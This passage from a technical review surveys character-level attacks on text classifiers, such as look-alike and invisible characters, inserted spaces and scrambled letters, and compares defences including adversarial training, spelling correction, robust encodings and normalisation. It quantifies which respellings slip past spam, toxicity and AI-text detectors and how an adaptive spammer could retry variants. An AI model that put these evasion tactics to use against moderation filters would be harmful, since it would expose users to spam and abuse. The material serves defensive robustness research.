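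With 300 messages, chance could move a detection rate of 79.7% up or down by about 4.6 points. The look-alike gap is too large to be due to chance, but differences of two or three points between models may not be. Some reported percentages, such as 99.74%, don't match any whole number of messages out of 300, so the number scored may have been different. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the altered messages for the model trained on all nine attacks came from the training set or the test set. If they came from the test set, that model's 99.5% on look-alikes could be too high, and the true gap smaller.

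### Filters on real phones

Salman and colleagues also sent respelt spam to three filtering apps: Mezo on Android, and SMS Shield and VeroSMS on the iPhone.

| Attack | Mezo | SMS Shield | VeroSMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6% | 78.5% | 79.3% |
| Deleted letter | 59.4% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Inserted space | 47.3% | 51.4% | 54.8% |
| Invisible characters | 42.6% | 45.2% | 46.3% |
| Look-alike characters | 41.2% | 42.7% | 40.4% |

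The apps did about as badly on look-alikes as BERT with ordinary training. They also lost 18 to 30 points when a single letter was deleted from each keyword, while BERT lost less than 4. The apps are therefore weak against simple edits as well as exotic ones that a developer might not have thought of. Their training is not public, so these figures don't test adversarial training. The team told the developers about the results six months before publication and received no reply. The team used one SIM card in one country, and other networks may treat unusual characters differently.

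Openly available models varied widely. One caught 99.7% of the unaltered spam but only 17.6% of spam with either invisible or look-alike characters. Another caught more spam after the team inserted letters (89.0%) than before (78.3%), so an alteration can also make spam easier to detect.

The three online spam-checking services received only unaltered messages and still did poorly. One missed 69% of the spam and another missed 85%. The third caught 83% of the spam but also flagged 65% of the legitimate messages.

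### When one vote for spam is enough

An alteration that fools one classifier may not fool another with a different architecture or tokeniser. Salman and colleagues therefore used several classifiers together and flagged a message if any of them classified it as spam. Their preferred combination joined the BERT model trained on two attacks with fastText and an LSTM, two older kinds of text classifier. It caught 88.6% of the spam with look-alike characters, compared with 79.7% for that BERT model alone. (The results table and one passage give 88.6%, but another passage gives 91.42%, which is not in the table.) Majority voting among the same three classifiers caught only 48.6%, because fastText and the LSTM often outvoted BERT.

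Flagging a message whenever any one model flags it also combines the false positives of all the models. BERT with ordinary training flagged 0.30% of legitimate messages, and the version trained on all nine attacks flagged 0.82%. The three-model combination flagged 2.94%, and a seven-model combination flagged 11.36%.

These rates weigh more heavily when spam is rare. If a share π of all messages is spam, and a filter catches a share t of the spam and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then the share of flagged messages that really are spam is

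πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

If 5% of messages are spam, Salman and colleagues calculate that 86.36% of the messages flagged by the BERT trained on all nine attacks would be spam. The same formula gives 64% for the three-model combination and 32% for the seven-model combination. For bank messages and one-time passwords, where a false alarm can lock someone out of an account, they recommend a majority or unanimous vote, although this gives up most of the protection against look-alikes.

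The three-model combination is useful mainly when the builder doesn't know which family of variants to expect. A single BERT with look-alikes in its training data caught 99.5% of them and raised fewer than a third as many false alarms as the combination.

### Earlier experiments on transfer between families

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, had run a stricter version of this test on translation into English. Their model built its representation of each word from the word's characters. They trained it on one kind of misspelling and tested it on others, altering every word they could. The natural errors came from corrections people made on Wikipedia and from language learners' writing. The table gives their results for French in BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches a human one from 0 to 100.

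| Trained on | Unaltered text | Scrambled letters | Keyboard slips | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 42.54 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Scrambled letters | 39.53 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Keyboard slips | 38.49 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Natural errors | 28.77 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| All three | 36.97 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

Training on one kind of error helped only with that kind. Training on scrambled letters even lowered the score on keyboard slips, from 8.26 to 3.11. Only the model trained on all three kinds did well on all of them, though it scored a few points lower on each than the model trained on that kind alone.

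Training on fully scrambled words transferred better to words with just two neighbouring letters swapped than the reverse. The model trained on full scrambling scored 39.46 on swaps, while the model trained on swaps scored 2.72 on full scrambling. A swap is one of many possible results of scrambling, so the broader training set contained the narrower one.

These results are much worse than the spam results, probably in part because the tasks differ. A translator needs nearly every word, but a spam filter can still recognise a message from its intact words.

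Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, challenged the finding that artificial errors don't prepare a model for natural ones. During training, they left 60% of words unchanged and applied a random character deletion, insertion, replacement or swap to each of the rest. They used the four types equally often and chose new errors on each pass through the data. On German text with the maximum amount of natural errors, this raised the translation score from 12.49 to 23.34, recovering about half of the points lost to the errors. French rose from 11.48 to 19.43 and Czech from 16.64 to 18.91. Scores on unaltered text changed by less than one point.

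The two results can be reconciled by looking at the kinds of errors used in training. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 natural German errors and found that 32% were omitted letters and 34% were phonetic, but none of their artificial errors removed a letter. Karpukhin and colleagues' artificial errors included deletions, and leaving these out lowered their German score from 23.34 to 14.96, while leaving out swaps hardly changed it (23.07). Training needed to include the mechanism behind many of the natural misspellings, but not the misspellings themselves. This fits the claim if it is about families of variants rather than individual ones.

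The same training made no clear difference on Reddit posts, a limit that matters for moderation. The score rose by 0.5 in one direction of translation and fell by 0.5 in the other. Karpukhin and colleagues note that many unusual spellings on Reddit are conventions far from the standard form, such as "catho" for the French "catholique", and that training on random single-letter errors is unlikely to prepare a model for them. They call the finding preliminary.

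Even training on the right family can leave gaps, depending on how much the family varies and on how the classifier reads text. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, trained and tested seven hate-speech classifiers on the same kind of alteration. They measured F1, which combines the share of hate speech caught with the share of flagged posts that are hateful, on a scale from 0 to 1. One word-based neural network scored 0.76 on unaltered tweets:

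| Alteration | F1 under attack | F1 after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed digits for letters | 0.09 | 0.77 |
| Random swaps of inner letters | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Added spaces | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| Removed spaces | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Digit substitutions follow a fixed scheme, so each word has only one respelling, which the training data can include. Swaps and added spaces are random, so they produce many spellings the model hasn't seen. When spaces are removed, a word-based model reads the whole post as one unknown word, and training on other unknown words doesn't help. Two classifiers that used short character sequences dropped only to 0.54 and 0.56 when spaces were removed, and adversarial training fully restored their scores.

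Look-alike characters allow a finer test, because a tester can withhold particular substitutes from training and still test on the same kind of attack. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, chose the training substitutes by comparing small images of characters. They chose the test substitutes using Unicode's written descriptions, which identify an "a" with a grave accent as a kind of "a", for example. On average, only four or five of a character's 20 nearest neighbours by one method were also neighbours by the other.

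When half of all characters were replaced, adversarial training raised the score for grouping words into phrases by 17 points, measured relative to the score on unaltered text. It raised the score for labelling parts of speech by 12 points, or by about 20 when the model also received character representations based on images of the characters. It didn't improve the conversion of spelling into pronunciation, where each letter matters, unless the test substitutes could also have occurred in training. Training on random replacement characters also helped, though less than training on similar-looking ones. Eger and colleagues suspect that some of the benefit is general because the model learns to rely less on any single piece of the input.

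The defences still fell well short of human readers. Six people recovered at least 93% of the characters in sentences where 80% had been replaced. At 90% replacement, the phrase-grouping model kept less than 60% of its normal score even with both defences. Toxic-comment classification was less affected than the other tasks, and its score fell by 30% only at 90% replacement. But the experiments replaced characters at random, and a writer who wants to avoid a filter would concentrate on the offensive words.

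### Why nudging the embeddings misses misspellings

Many training methods for language models don't alter the text at all. They make small changes to the embeddings, the vectors for its tokens. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, examined where this leaves misspelt words. For a text x with embeddings e = E(x), the method calculates the gradient g of the loss, which gives the direction in which a small change to e raises the loss fastest. It then trains the model on

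e + ε × sign(g),

where ε is a small step, typically 0.0001. Every coordinate moves by ε in whichever direction hurts the model more. The set of allowed alterations is thus a tiny box around the original vectors.

A misspelling usually falls far outside that box because it can replace a token with several unrelated ones. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) supports this explanation, since the damage from 16 character alterations closely tracked the number of extra tokens.

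Cohen and colleagues therefore added a version that works on real misspellings. It lists the single-character variants z of a text and picks the one with the largest value of

⟨g, E(z) − E(x)⟩,

the inner product of the gradient with the actual change in the embeddings. This estimates which variant would raise the loss most without running the model on each one. They compared the methods on a task that asks how two words are related, after training on 1,000 unaltered examples.

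| Training | Unaltered | Deleted letter | Swapped letters | Doubled letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.81% | 60.67% | 56.82% | 68.51% |
| Small changes to embeddings | 89.83% | 60.84% | 57.22% | 68.66% |
| With misspellings added | 89.61% | 65.14% | 62.80% | 72.54% |

Adversarial training that altered the embeddings raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs. Training on misspellings raised it by 4 to 6 points, but accuracy was still 17 to 27 points lower than on unaltered words. Adversarial training can therefore offer almost no protection against typing errors if it alters embeddings instead of spelling.

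A model can become less sensitive to character noise without training on character changes. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, training on altered words reduced a model's sensitivity to character noise from 0.30 to 0.17, the same reduction as training on altered characters. Both methods changed the token sequence, which small changes to the embeddings never do.

### Detectors of AI-written text

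Sai Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Attack*, trained a detector of AI-written news on a wide range of attacks and tested it on the same ones. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts. The detector caught 98.7% of AI texts with invisible characters and 84.3% with deleted letters, but only 43.5% with look-alike characters and 59.3% with a mixture of character attacks, even though its training had included all of these attacks.

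This contrasts sharply with the 99.5% that BERT reached on spam with look-alikes after full training, at a similar false-alarm rate. The difference may arise because spam contains telltale words that a model can learn to recognise in altered form, while the signs of AI authorship are spread thinly through a text and look-alikes disturb many of them at once.

The test set also held only about 109 human texts, a tenth of the 1,087 in the collection. A false-positive rate of 1% therefore amounts to a single text, so one unusual human writer could shift the results at that threshold considerably. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector caught 74.3% of the texts with look-alikes.

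Sai Teja and colleagues did better by combining training with normalisation. Their second detector normalises the text, measures the change using edit distance and other metrics, and passes these measurements to the classifier along with the text. It caught 92.1% of texts with look-alikes and 91.2% with mixed attacks at the 1% threshold. An attacker who knew about the measurements could try to keep them small, but the team leaves testing this to future work.

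### Fixed alterations and attackers who adapt

Holding back a family is a good way to measure transfer, because any protection against it must come from the other training data or from the model itself. It doesn't test a filter against an adaptive attacker. Salman and colleagues assume a black-box attacker, but they tested the retrained models on messages they had respelt beforehand. Nobody searched for the new models' weak points. (Abad Rocamora and colleagues do search for damaging edits during training, and their results appear with the experiments on spelling correction.)

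One simple way for a spammer to adapt is to prepare a version of each message with each of the eight attacks that survive delivery, then send whichever version gets through. The spam figures put bounds on how often this would work. Against the BERT trained on two attacks, it would work for at least 20.3% of messages, the share that get through with look-alikes alone, and at most 29.3%, the sum of the miss rates for all eight attacks. Against the BERT trained on all nine, the range is 5.4% to 11.2%.

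Those upper limits hold only for the variants tested. A spammer could also move the altered letter after each failure, try a different look-alike or combine two attacks in one message. The experiment did not cover these tactics, and their success rate could be much higher.

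## Experiments on spelling correction

Spelling correction initially looked like the better of the two defences. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, tested both on a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. One well-chosen edit per review cut the model's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. Adversarial training raised accuracy only to 47.0%, whereas a word recogniser that corrected the text before classification raised it to 75.0%. In later experiments with different rules for the attacker, adversarial training did better than spelling correction.

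### A recogniser that ignores the order of the middle letters

The recogniser is a neural network that takes a whole sentence and outputs one word for each string between spaces. For each string, it receives the first letter, the last letter and how many times each letter appears in between, but not the order of those middle letters. "Doctor" and "dcotor" therefore give the same input, as do "casual" and "causal", which the network can tell apart only by the words around them. The design follows experiments on reading, in which people could still understand words with jumbled middles if the first and last letters stayed in place.

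To train the recogniser, Pruthi and colleagues altered the words of film reviews by adding, dropping or swapping inner letters, or by replacing one with a neighbour on the keyboard. The network learned to output the original words. It has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and labels everything else as unknown. The researchers tried three ways of handling an unknown string: passing it on unchanged, replacing it with the neutral word "a", or passing it to a second recogniser with a vocabulary of 78,470 words.

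The attacker in their tests used the same four kinds of edit, left the first and last letters of words unchanged, and skipped very common words and words of fewer than four letters. It could try every edit these rules allowed until one changed the label. In a check of 50 altered reviews that had fooled the classifier, 48 still conveyed the original opinion to readers.

| BERT with | Unaltered | One edit | Two edits |
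|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| An open-source spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown strings unchanged | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, second recogniser for unknown strings | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, "a" for unknown strings | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

When the attacker could only swap letters, the last version's accuracy stayed at 88.3% after one or two swaps, because swapping inner letters doesn't change the recogniser's input. Added letters were the hardest edits to undo, and accuracy fell to 78.0% after one and 74.0% after two.

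The most accurate version of the defence, which uses the second recogniser, got 6.9% of words wrong on reviews with an edit in every eligible word. The version that substitutes "a" got 10.6% wrong but protected the classifier better. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the recogniser's sensitivity. To measure it, they alter one word of a sentence in every way the rules allow, then divide the number of different outputs from the recogniser by the number of alterations. Lower sensitivity means an attacker can produce fewer different inputs to the classifier, and so has fewer chances to fool it. For classifiers like BERT, sensitivity was 30.3% when unknown strings passed through unchanged, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with the neutral word "a".

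### Robust encodings

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) builds a defence on this idea. It replaces each word with a code shared by similarly spelt words, rather than trying to guess the intended word, and trains the classifier on the codes.

If "from" and "form" share a code, the typo "fom" can share it too, so there is no need to determine which word the writer meant. But the classifier can no longer distinguish between the two words.

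The simplest version puts any two words that share a possible misspelling into one cluster. Since "from" may share a misspelling with one word and "form" with another, clusters can grow into long chains of words that have little to do with each other. The better version weighs two aims against each other. For a clustering C of the dictionary, it looks for a high value of

Φ(C) = γ × Fid(C) + (1 − γ) × Stab(C).

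Stab(C), or stability, is higher the fewer different codes an attacker can give a word by misspelling it. Fid(C), or fidelity, is higher the better the codes preserve the differences between words. Both count frequent words more heavily than rare ones, and γ sets the balance. Jones and colleagues used γ = 0.3. From their definition of fidelity, one can work out that putting two words with frequencies p and q into one cluster lowers it by

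2pq / (p + q).

The penalty for merging two words that each make up a thousandth of all text is 0.001. If one of them is instead a hundred times rarer, the penalty is about 0.00002, a fiftieth as much. The method therefore readily merges rare words into common ones.

The dictionary contains 100,000 words. Each cluster's code is its most frequent word, so that BERT still receives English words. All strings that aren't misspellings of any dictionary word become the same blank.

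Jones and colleagues let the attacker make one edit in *every* word, again without changing the first and last letters. Even "the movie was miserable" then has 431,842,320 variants. But a sentence's variants usually produce only a few code sequences, and for about two thirds of the film reviews they all produce the same one. Jones and colleagues could therefore run the classifier on every sequence and measure exactly how often no allowed attack can succeed. The table gives averages over six tasks, including film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

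| BERT with | Unaltered | Under a limited search for damaging edits | Under every allowed variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.2% | 6.6% | not computable |
| Training on randomly altered copies | 83.1% | 12.2% | not computable |
| The recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues | 78.2% | 35.3% | not computable |
| Robust encodings | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

The recogniser's 35.3% was the first sign that it depended on the attacker changing only a few words. The kinds of edit were nearly the same as before, but the attacker could now alter every word instead of one or two.

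Robust encodings resisted attacks far better, but they lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 10.1 points on average. Accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.8% to 83.1%. On one of the tasks that test whether one sentence follows from another, it fell from 84.6% to 69.1%, probably because such judgments can depend on a single word.

The method comes close to an ideal defence when the attacker may only shuffle a word's inner letters, because a code made from the first letter, the sorted inner letters and the last letter is the same for every variant of the word. With codes built on this principle, accuracy was 81.4% both on unaltered text and under the worst possible attack. The same kind of attack reduced plain BERT's accuracy to 15.7%. A static defence can thus cover an entire family of variants, including respellings that nobody has ever written, if its builder can state precisely what they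 all have in common.

### When the attacker breaks the rules

Abad Rocamora and colleagues noticed that both defences had faced attackers who obeyed the same five constraints:

- never edit the same word twice
- never change a word's first character
- never change its last character
- never edit a word of fewer than four characters
- use only lowercase English letters.

These rules describe only one way to keep a text readable. Of the five respellings of "doctor" in the table of variant families, only "docter" satisfies them all. "Doctro" changes the last letter, and the other three use a look-alike, an invisible character or a space, none of which is a lowercase English letter.

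They attacked both defences with their edit-by-edit search, allowing up to ten edits per film review. They ran it with all five constraints, with each one dropped in turn, and with no constraints. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Constraints in force | Recogniser | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| All except "lowercase English letters only" | 99.22% | 98.09% |
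| All except "keep the first character" | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| All except "keep the last character" | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| All except "leave short words alone" | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| All except "one edit per word" | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| None | 100.00% | 100.00% |

With the rules in force, robust encodings stopped almost all attacks. Dropping the rule about letters was enough to raise the attack success rate from 0.96% to 98.09%.

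The size of each jump depends on how firmly the rule is built into the defence. Both systems treat any string between two spaces as a word. An attacker allowed to insert spaces can therefore split a word into two strings, which the systems correct or encode separately and cannot rejoin. Deleting a space makes the systems treat two words as one. The first and last letters matter because the recogniser receives them separately as fixed points, and because Jones and colleagues formed their clusters from misspellings that keep both letters in place. A string with a new first letter may be assigned to the wrong cluster or become a blank.

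The rule about short words made no difference to robust encodings because Jones and colleagues had never assumed it. Their own examples of attacks include "thae" for "the". Their guarantee does not cover a second edit in the same word, yet allowing one raised the attack's success rate only to 5.46%. Perhaps most words with two edits became blanks, and the rest of the review was enough to classify it.

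Some of these successes may not be character variants in the sense used here. If an attacker may change the first letter, "warm" can become "harm", which would mislead a human reader too. Abad Rocamora and colleagues accept that a single word may lose its meaning if the sentence as a whole keeps it. They checked this with an automatic similarity score, which averaged 0.90 out of 1 for the unrestricted attacks on the recogniser. Such a score is weaker evidence than asking readers, so there is some doubt about the figures for first and last letters. There is less doubt about the figures for inserted spaces and punctuation marks, which don't usually mislead readers.

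Against an unrestricted attacker, the recogniser may have made BERT easier to fool. Every attack on the defended model succeeded, with 1.28 edits on average. Each attack takes at least one edit, so at most 28% needed more than one. A single edit was therefore enough for at least 72% of the reviews, compared with 64.0% for BERT with no defence.

### Training or correction?

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also used their search in adversarial training, making one edit per training example. They compared this with ordinary training and with an existing method that trains on replaced words instead of characters.

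| Training | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Success of a one-character attack | Success of a word-replacement attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4% | 64.0% | 95.2% |
| Against character edits | 87.2% | 20.3% | 95.2% |
| Against word replacement | 80.9% | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Training against character edits cut the success of such attacks by more than two thirds but lowered accuracy by 5.2 points. It didn't help against attacks that replace words. Training on replaced words didn't help against character edits, although *When Is Noise Response Universal?* found that training on altered words made a model less sensitive to random character noise. Evidently, protection from random noise doesn't guarantee protection from an attacker who searches for the most damaging edit.

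From these results, Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is more promising than spelling correction. Pruthi and colleagues had recommended the opposite five years earlier.

Part of the disagreement arises because "adversarial training" refers to two different procedures. Pruthi and colleagues collected altered reviews that fooled the current model, trained it further on a random sample of them, and repeated this until robustness stopped improving. The model learned those examples but failed on respellings of words it had not seen in altered form. Neither its accuracy on unaltered reviews nor its robustness changed much. Abad Rocamora and colleagues searched for a damaging edit throughout training, as in the worst-case formula, and used a training objective that trades some accuracy for stability. The second procedure protects better, as these differences would suggest.

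The other part comes from the choice of attacker, because each team's preferred defence had been trained on the attack it faced. Pruthi and colleagues tested the recogniser on the same four kinds of edit it had learned to undo. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested their hardened classifier against the same search that had supplied its training examples, while the recogniser they compared it with faced edits that its builders had excluded.

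Even so, the evidence favours adversarial training over spelling correction. On the same kind of review, one unrestricted edit beat the recogniser at least 72% of the time and the adversarially trained classifier 20.3% of the time. A fairer comparison would first retrain the recogniser on edits to the first and last letters, which would probably help. Retraining alone would not fix errors caused by edits to spaces, because the network outputs one word per string regardless of its training data.

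### An early test on commercial services

Before either the recogniser or robust encodings existed, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) warned in *TEXTBUGGER* about attacks that the defender doesn't know. Their attack either changes a word's characters in one of four ways (inserting a space, deleting a character, swapping characters, or substituting a look-alike or neighbouring key) or replaces the word with a related one. They tried it on five toxicity detectors, then ran the altered comments through Microsoft's context-aware spell checker and resubmitted them.

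| Toxicity detector | Attack success | After spell checking |
|---|---|---|
| Google Perspective | 60.1% | 35.6% |
| IBM classifier | 61.8% | 14.8% |
| Facebook fastText | 58.2% | 29.0% |
| ParallelDots | 82.1% | 40.3% |
| Aylien | 68.4% | 42.7% |

Spell checking stopped about 40% to 75% of the attacks that had worked. Unlike the recogniser, a commercial spell checker could repair many split words, and on film reviews inserted spaces were the easiest change to correct. Replaced words were the hardest, with fewer than 10% corrected, because the replacements are correctly spelt. Word replacements are not character variants, so the figures in the right-hand column somewhat overstate how badly spell checking does on respellings.

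In another respect, the figures overstate how well spelling correction works. Li and colleagues chose the alterations to fool detectors without a spell checker, and an attacker who knew about the checker could favour the changes it tends to miss.

Adversarial training worked well in the same paper, where classifiers were trained and tested on the same attack. Li and colleagues added 2,000 altered texts to the training data of three of their own toxicity classifiers, and the attack's success rate fell from 82.5–94.8% to 11.0–27.6%. They noted that a defender needs to know how an attack works and have enough examples of it, but real attackers usually provide neither. They therefore called the method "limited in defending unknown adversarial attacks", a limitation that later experiments with Zéroe measured.

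### Zéroe and a corrector that never trained on errors

Eger and Benz built the Zéroe benchmark from their catalogue of alterations. They used it to compare three kinds of adversarial training for RoBERTa models that label parts of speech, judge whether one sentence follows from another, and classify toxic comments. The table shows the average improvement under attack, in points relative to the score on unaltered text.

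| Trained on | Parts of speech | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The alteration used in the test | 16 | 20 | 12 |
| One other alteration | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| All the other alterations | 4 | 10 | 9 |

Training on varied alterations protected better against an unknown alteration than training on any single one. It gave a quarter of the full benefit in part-of-speech tagging, half in sentence-pair tasks and three quarters in toxic comment detection. The last figure matters most for moderation, and it is considerably better than one would expect from the unqualified claim about static defences.

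In the part-of-speech task, the alterations also fell into groups. Training on one way of removing or replacing characters tended to help against others of that kind, and training on either kind of shuffling helped against the other. Sound-alikes belonged to neither group. Almost any training helped against look-alikes, which seems at odds with the spam experiment, where look-alikes were the only held-out attack with a large gap.

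Eger and Benz suspected that a correction layer in front of RoBERTa would fix many of the remaining errors. Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021) tested this idea in *BERT-Defense*. They applied the Zéroe alterations to 400 sentences and measured how well different systems restored them. An ordinary spell checker and the recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues both did poorly, especially on sentences with the spaces between words removed. The recogniser was competitive with the paper's new method only on shuffled inner letters, which its design fits exactly.

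Their own method doesn't train on misspellings at all. It is close to the formula P(w) × P(s | w) from the introduction, with better estimates of both terms:

1. A version of edit distance compares each string with every entry in BERT's vocabulary and turns the distances into probabilities. It also considers different ways of cutting the string into words, so "runningin" can become "running in".
2. The program hides one word at a time and asks BERT which words would fit the gap. It multiplies these probabilities by those from the first step and goes on to the next word, passing over the sentence about twice so that each improved guess helps with its neighbours.
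3. If several ways of cutting up the sentence remain, the language model GPT helps to pick the most plausible one.

For most alterations, this method perfectly restored 15 to 35 percentage points more sentences than the two older systems did. It beat a network trained to undo misspellings without using any information about the attack, which is evidence against the claim that static defences cover only the attacks their builders knew about. The method uses BERT's information about English, which applies to many families of alterations.

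A second version includes knowledge of the attacks. It counts replacing a character with a look-alike, or adding vowels to a string that has none, as a smaller edit, and it treats anagrams of a dictionary word as close to that word. Keller and colleagues paid 27 crowd workers to restore some of the same sentences. This version matched the workers, while the version without that knowledge did slightly worse. The extra rules helped most with shuffled letters and missing vowels, the attacks Keller and colleagues had written them for. People were still better at sound-alikes, the open family.

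The comparison with people needs caution because the crowd workers had seen only three worked examples and made mistakes even when copying unaltered sentences. Also, no one searched for respellings that would defeat this particular corrector.

When BERT-Defense fails, it produces a fluent sentence with a different meaning. For example, it turned "Two larg dog runnin in some grass" into a sentence about a single large dog. The older systems tend to leave a badly damaged word as it is or produce an ungrammatical sentence, which at least shows that something went wrong. A moderation model that received BERT-Defense's output would classify a sentence the user never wrote, with no sign of the error.

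### Detecting a misspelling is easier than repairing it

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found the same problem with newer language models. They swapped neighbouring letters in 10% of the words in arithmetic problems and reading questions, and built a defence that uses only the misspelt text. It flags words that are rare, improbable in context according to a small language model, or split by the tokeniser into unusually many pieces.

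Detection worked reasonably well, with an F1 score between 0.77 and 0.81 for finding misspelt words. Repairing them was harder. The program restored 67.0% of the misspelt words by replacing each flagged word with the most frequent dictionary word within two edits. A stricter version, which allowed only one edit and left the word unchanged when it had no good candidate, restored 69.9%. Between 22% and 25% of repairs were false. This rate is presumably a share of the flagged words and not of all correct words, because the defence did not significantly harm text without typing errors.

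Zhu and colleagues tested a spelling corrector that restored two thirds of the words, using four models and two tasks. It did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the eight combinations, and significantly reduced it in one. When the researchers gave the models the exact tokens of the original text, all the lost accuracy returned. A perfect corrector would therefore have solved the problem, but this one's mistakes cancelled out its benefits. The researchers' explanation is that an odd fragment at least signals an error to the model, whereas a fluent wrong word changes the question without any such signal.

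Other kinds of repair were no more reliable. An ordinary spell checker recovered at most 30% of the lost accuracy, and it lowered accuracy further for swapped letters on both tasks. Asking the model to rewrite the text before answering cut accuracy on the reading questions from 73% to 13% because the rewriting changed the passage itself. Using a much larger model as the rewriter fully restored accuracy in one of the four conditions and had no effect in the other three.

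A spelling corrector can't detect an error that produces another valid word or number. Swapping two letters of "three" gives "there", and swapping the digits of 48 gives 84. Of the arithmetic questions the models had previously answered correctly, they got 77% wrong when an alteration affected a number and 33% wrong otherwise. A human reader couldn't recover 48 from 84 either, so 84 isn't a variant of 48 by the definition used here.

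This makes the study a harsh test for a spam filter or toxicity detector, which seldom depends on a single number and can often classify a message correctly despite one wrong word. But the study's misspellings were random, and a wrong correction does the most damage in the words an attacker would target.

### Names, slang and dialect

A corrector runs on every message, and most messages contain no attack. If it wrongly changes one correct word in a hundred, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it changes at least one word in a 50-word message is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Keller and colleagues found that every corrector they compared introduced some errors into unaltered sentences. BERT-Defense introduced slightly more than the ordinary spell checker and fewer than the recogniser.

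These mistakes affect some words more than others. Pruthi and colleagues found this when they moved from film reviews to judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Replacing unknown strings with "a" lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered pairs from 89.0% to 84.0%, because the recogniser removed correctly spelt names. Passing unknown strings through unchanged kept accuracy at 89.0%. It also protected the classifier better against one edit (84.5% compared with 82.5%) and only slightly less well against two (81.5% compared with 82.5%). They used only 200 pairs, so the differences under attack may be due to chance, but on this task replacing unknown strings removed names and added very little protection.

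Apart from the capital, "Brian", "brain" and "bairn" (a Scots and northern English word for a child) are the same input to the recogniser, because they have the same first letter, last letter and set of inner letters. It has to use context to choose between them, and if its 10,000-word vocabulary includes only "brain", the best it can do for the other two is label them unknown. Even in ordinary film reviews, 5.25% of the words had never occurred in the training reviews.

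Robust encodings have the same bias because their objective barely penalizes merging a rare word into a common one. The words most likely to lose their own code are therefore those that are rare in the text used to count frequencies. Jones and colleagues took their dictionary from a corpus of contemporary American English. A regional word that thousands of people use every day may be rare in that corpus or missing from it. If it is missing and resembles no dictionary word, it becomes a blank like any other unknown string.

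On a platform, a false correction can turn a harmless dialect word into an insult and get its writer flagged, or turn a slang insult into a harmless word and let it through. The first mistake would mainly affect people whose names and speech are missing from the dictionary, which makes it a fairness problem as well as a practical one. Average accuracy on benchmark sentences probably understates this problem, since those sentences are mostly in standard English.

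Training on a community's own language should reduce the problem. In the experiments on film reviews, the recogniser trained on those reviews, with the larger recogniser as a fallback, got 6.9% of the words wrong, compared with 8.7% for the larger recogniser alone. But a dictionary collected from a community's messages goes out of date as people coin new words. It can also pick up the respellings that people use to get past the filter, and a corrector that has learned these as ordinary words will leave them unchanged.

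## Normalisation rules tested on character tricks they were not written for

Unlike spelling correction, normalisation needs no dictionary, because its rules apply to characters in any word. For a closed family such as invisible characters, the list of characters to change could in principle be complete, but someone has to write the list, usually with particular tricks in mind.

### Changes that readers can't see

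In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) attacked systems without such rules. The targets were five open models and three commercial services for tasks such as translation and toxicity detection. The attacks used four kinds of alteration that leave a text looking the same, or nearly the same, on screen: invisible characters, look-alikes, control characters that change the display order, and control characters that erase a neighbouring letter, as the backspace key does. A search program with black-box access chose up to five alterations per text. All the systems were vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds.

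Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's open toxicity classifier, although the other three kinds of character attack lowered its performance by up to 75%. Boucher and colleagues think its tokeniser probably discards the invisible characters they used. If so, the tokeniser blocked the attack by unintentionally normalising the text.

Their most general defence ignores character codes. A program draws the text as an image, reads the image with optical character recognition (OCR), and passes the result to the model. On a translation model, this stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or erased letters, and most attacks with look-alikes. It also lowered the translation score on unaltered text by 6.2%, because OCR makes mistakes.

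The search program had chosen those attacks against the model without OCR, so the test was not adaptive. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) later searched for attacks on the combined system, using small accent marks that people ignore when reading. With five marks, the accuracy of the IBM classifier behind an OCR program fell from 87.6% to 31.8%. Deleting the marks before rendering the text as an image stops this attack, but the defender is then writing rules about characters again.

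### What each step does and misses

A normaliser usually combines three kinds of rule.

NFKC is the usual choice for compatibility folding. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), it first breaks each character into its parts, replacing styled characters with plain ones. It then sorts accent marks into a standard order and rejoins letters and accents where a combined character exists. For example, NFKC turns the wide letters "ｄｏｃｔｏｒ" into "doctor" and the single character "ﬁ" into an "f" and an "i".

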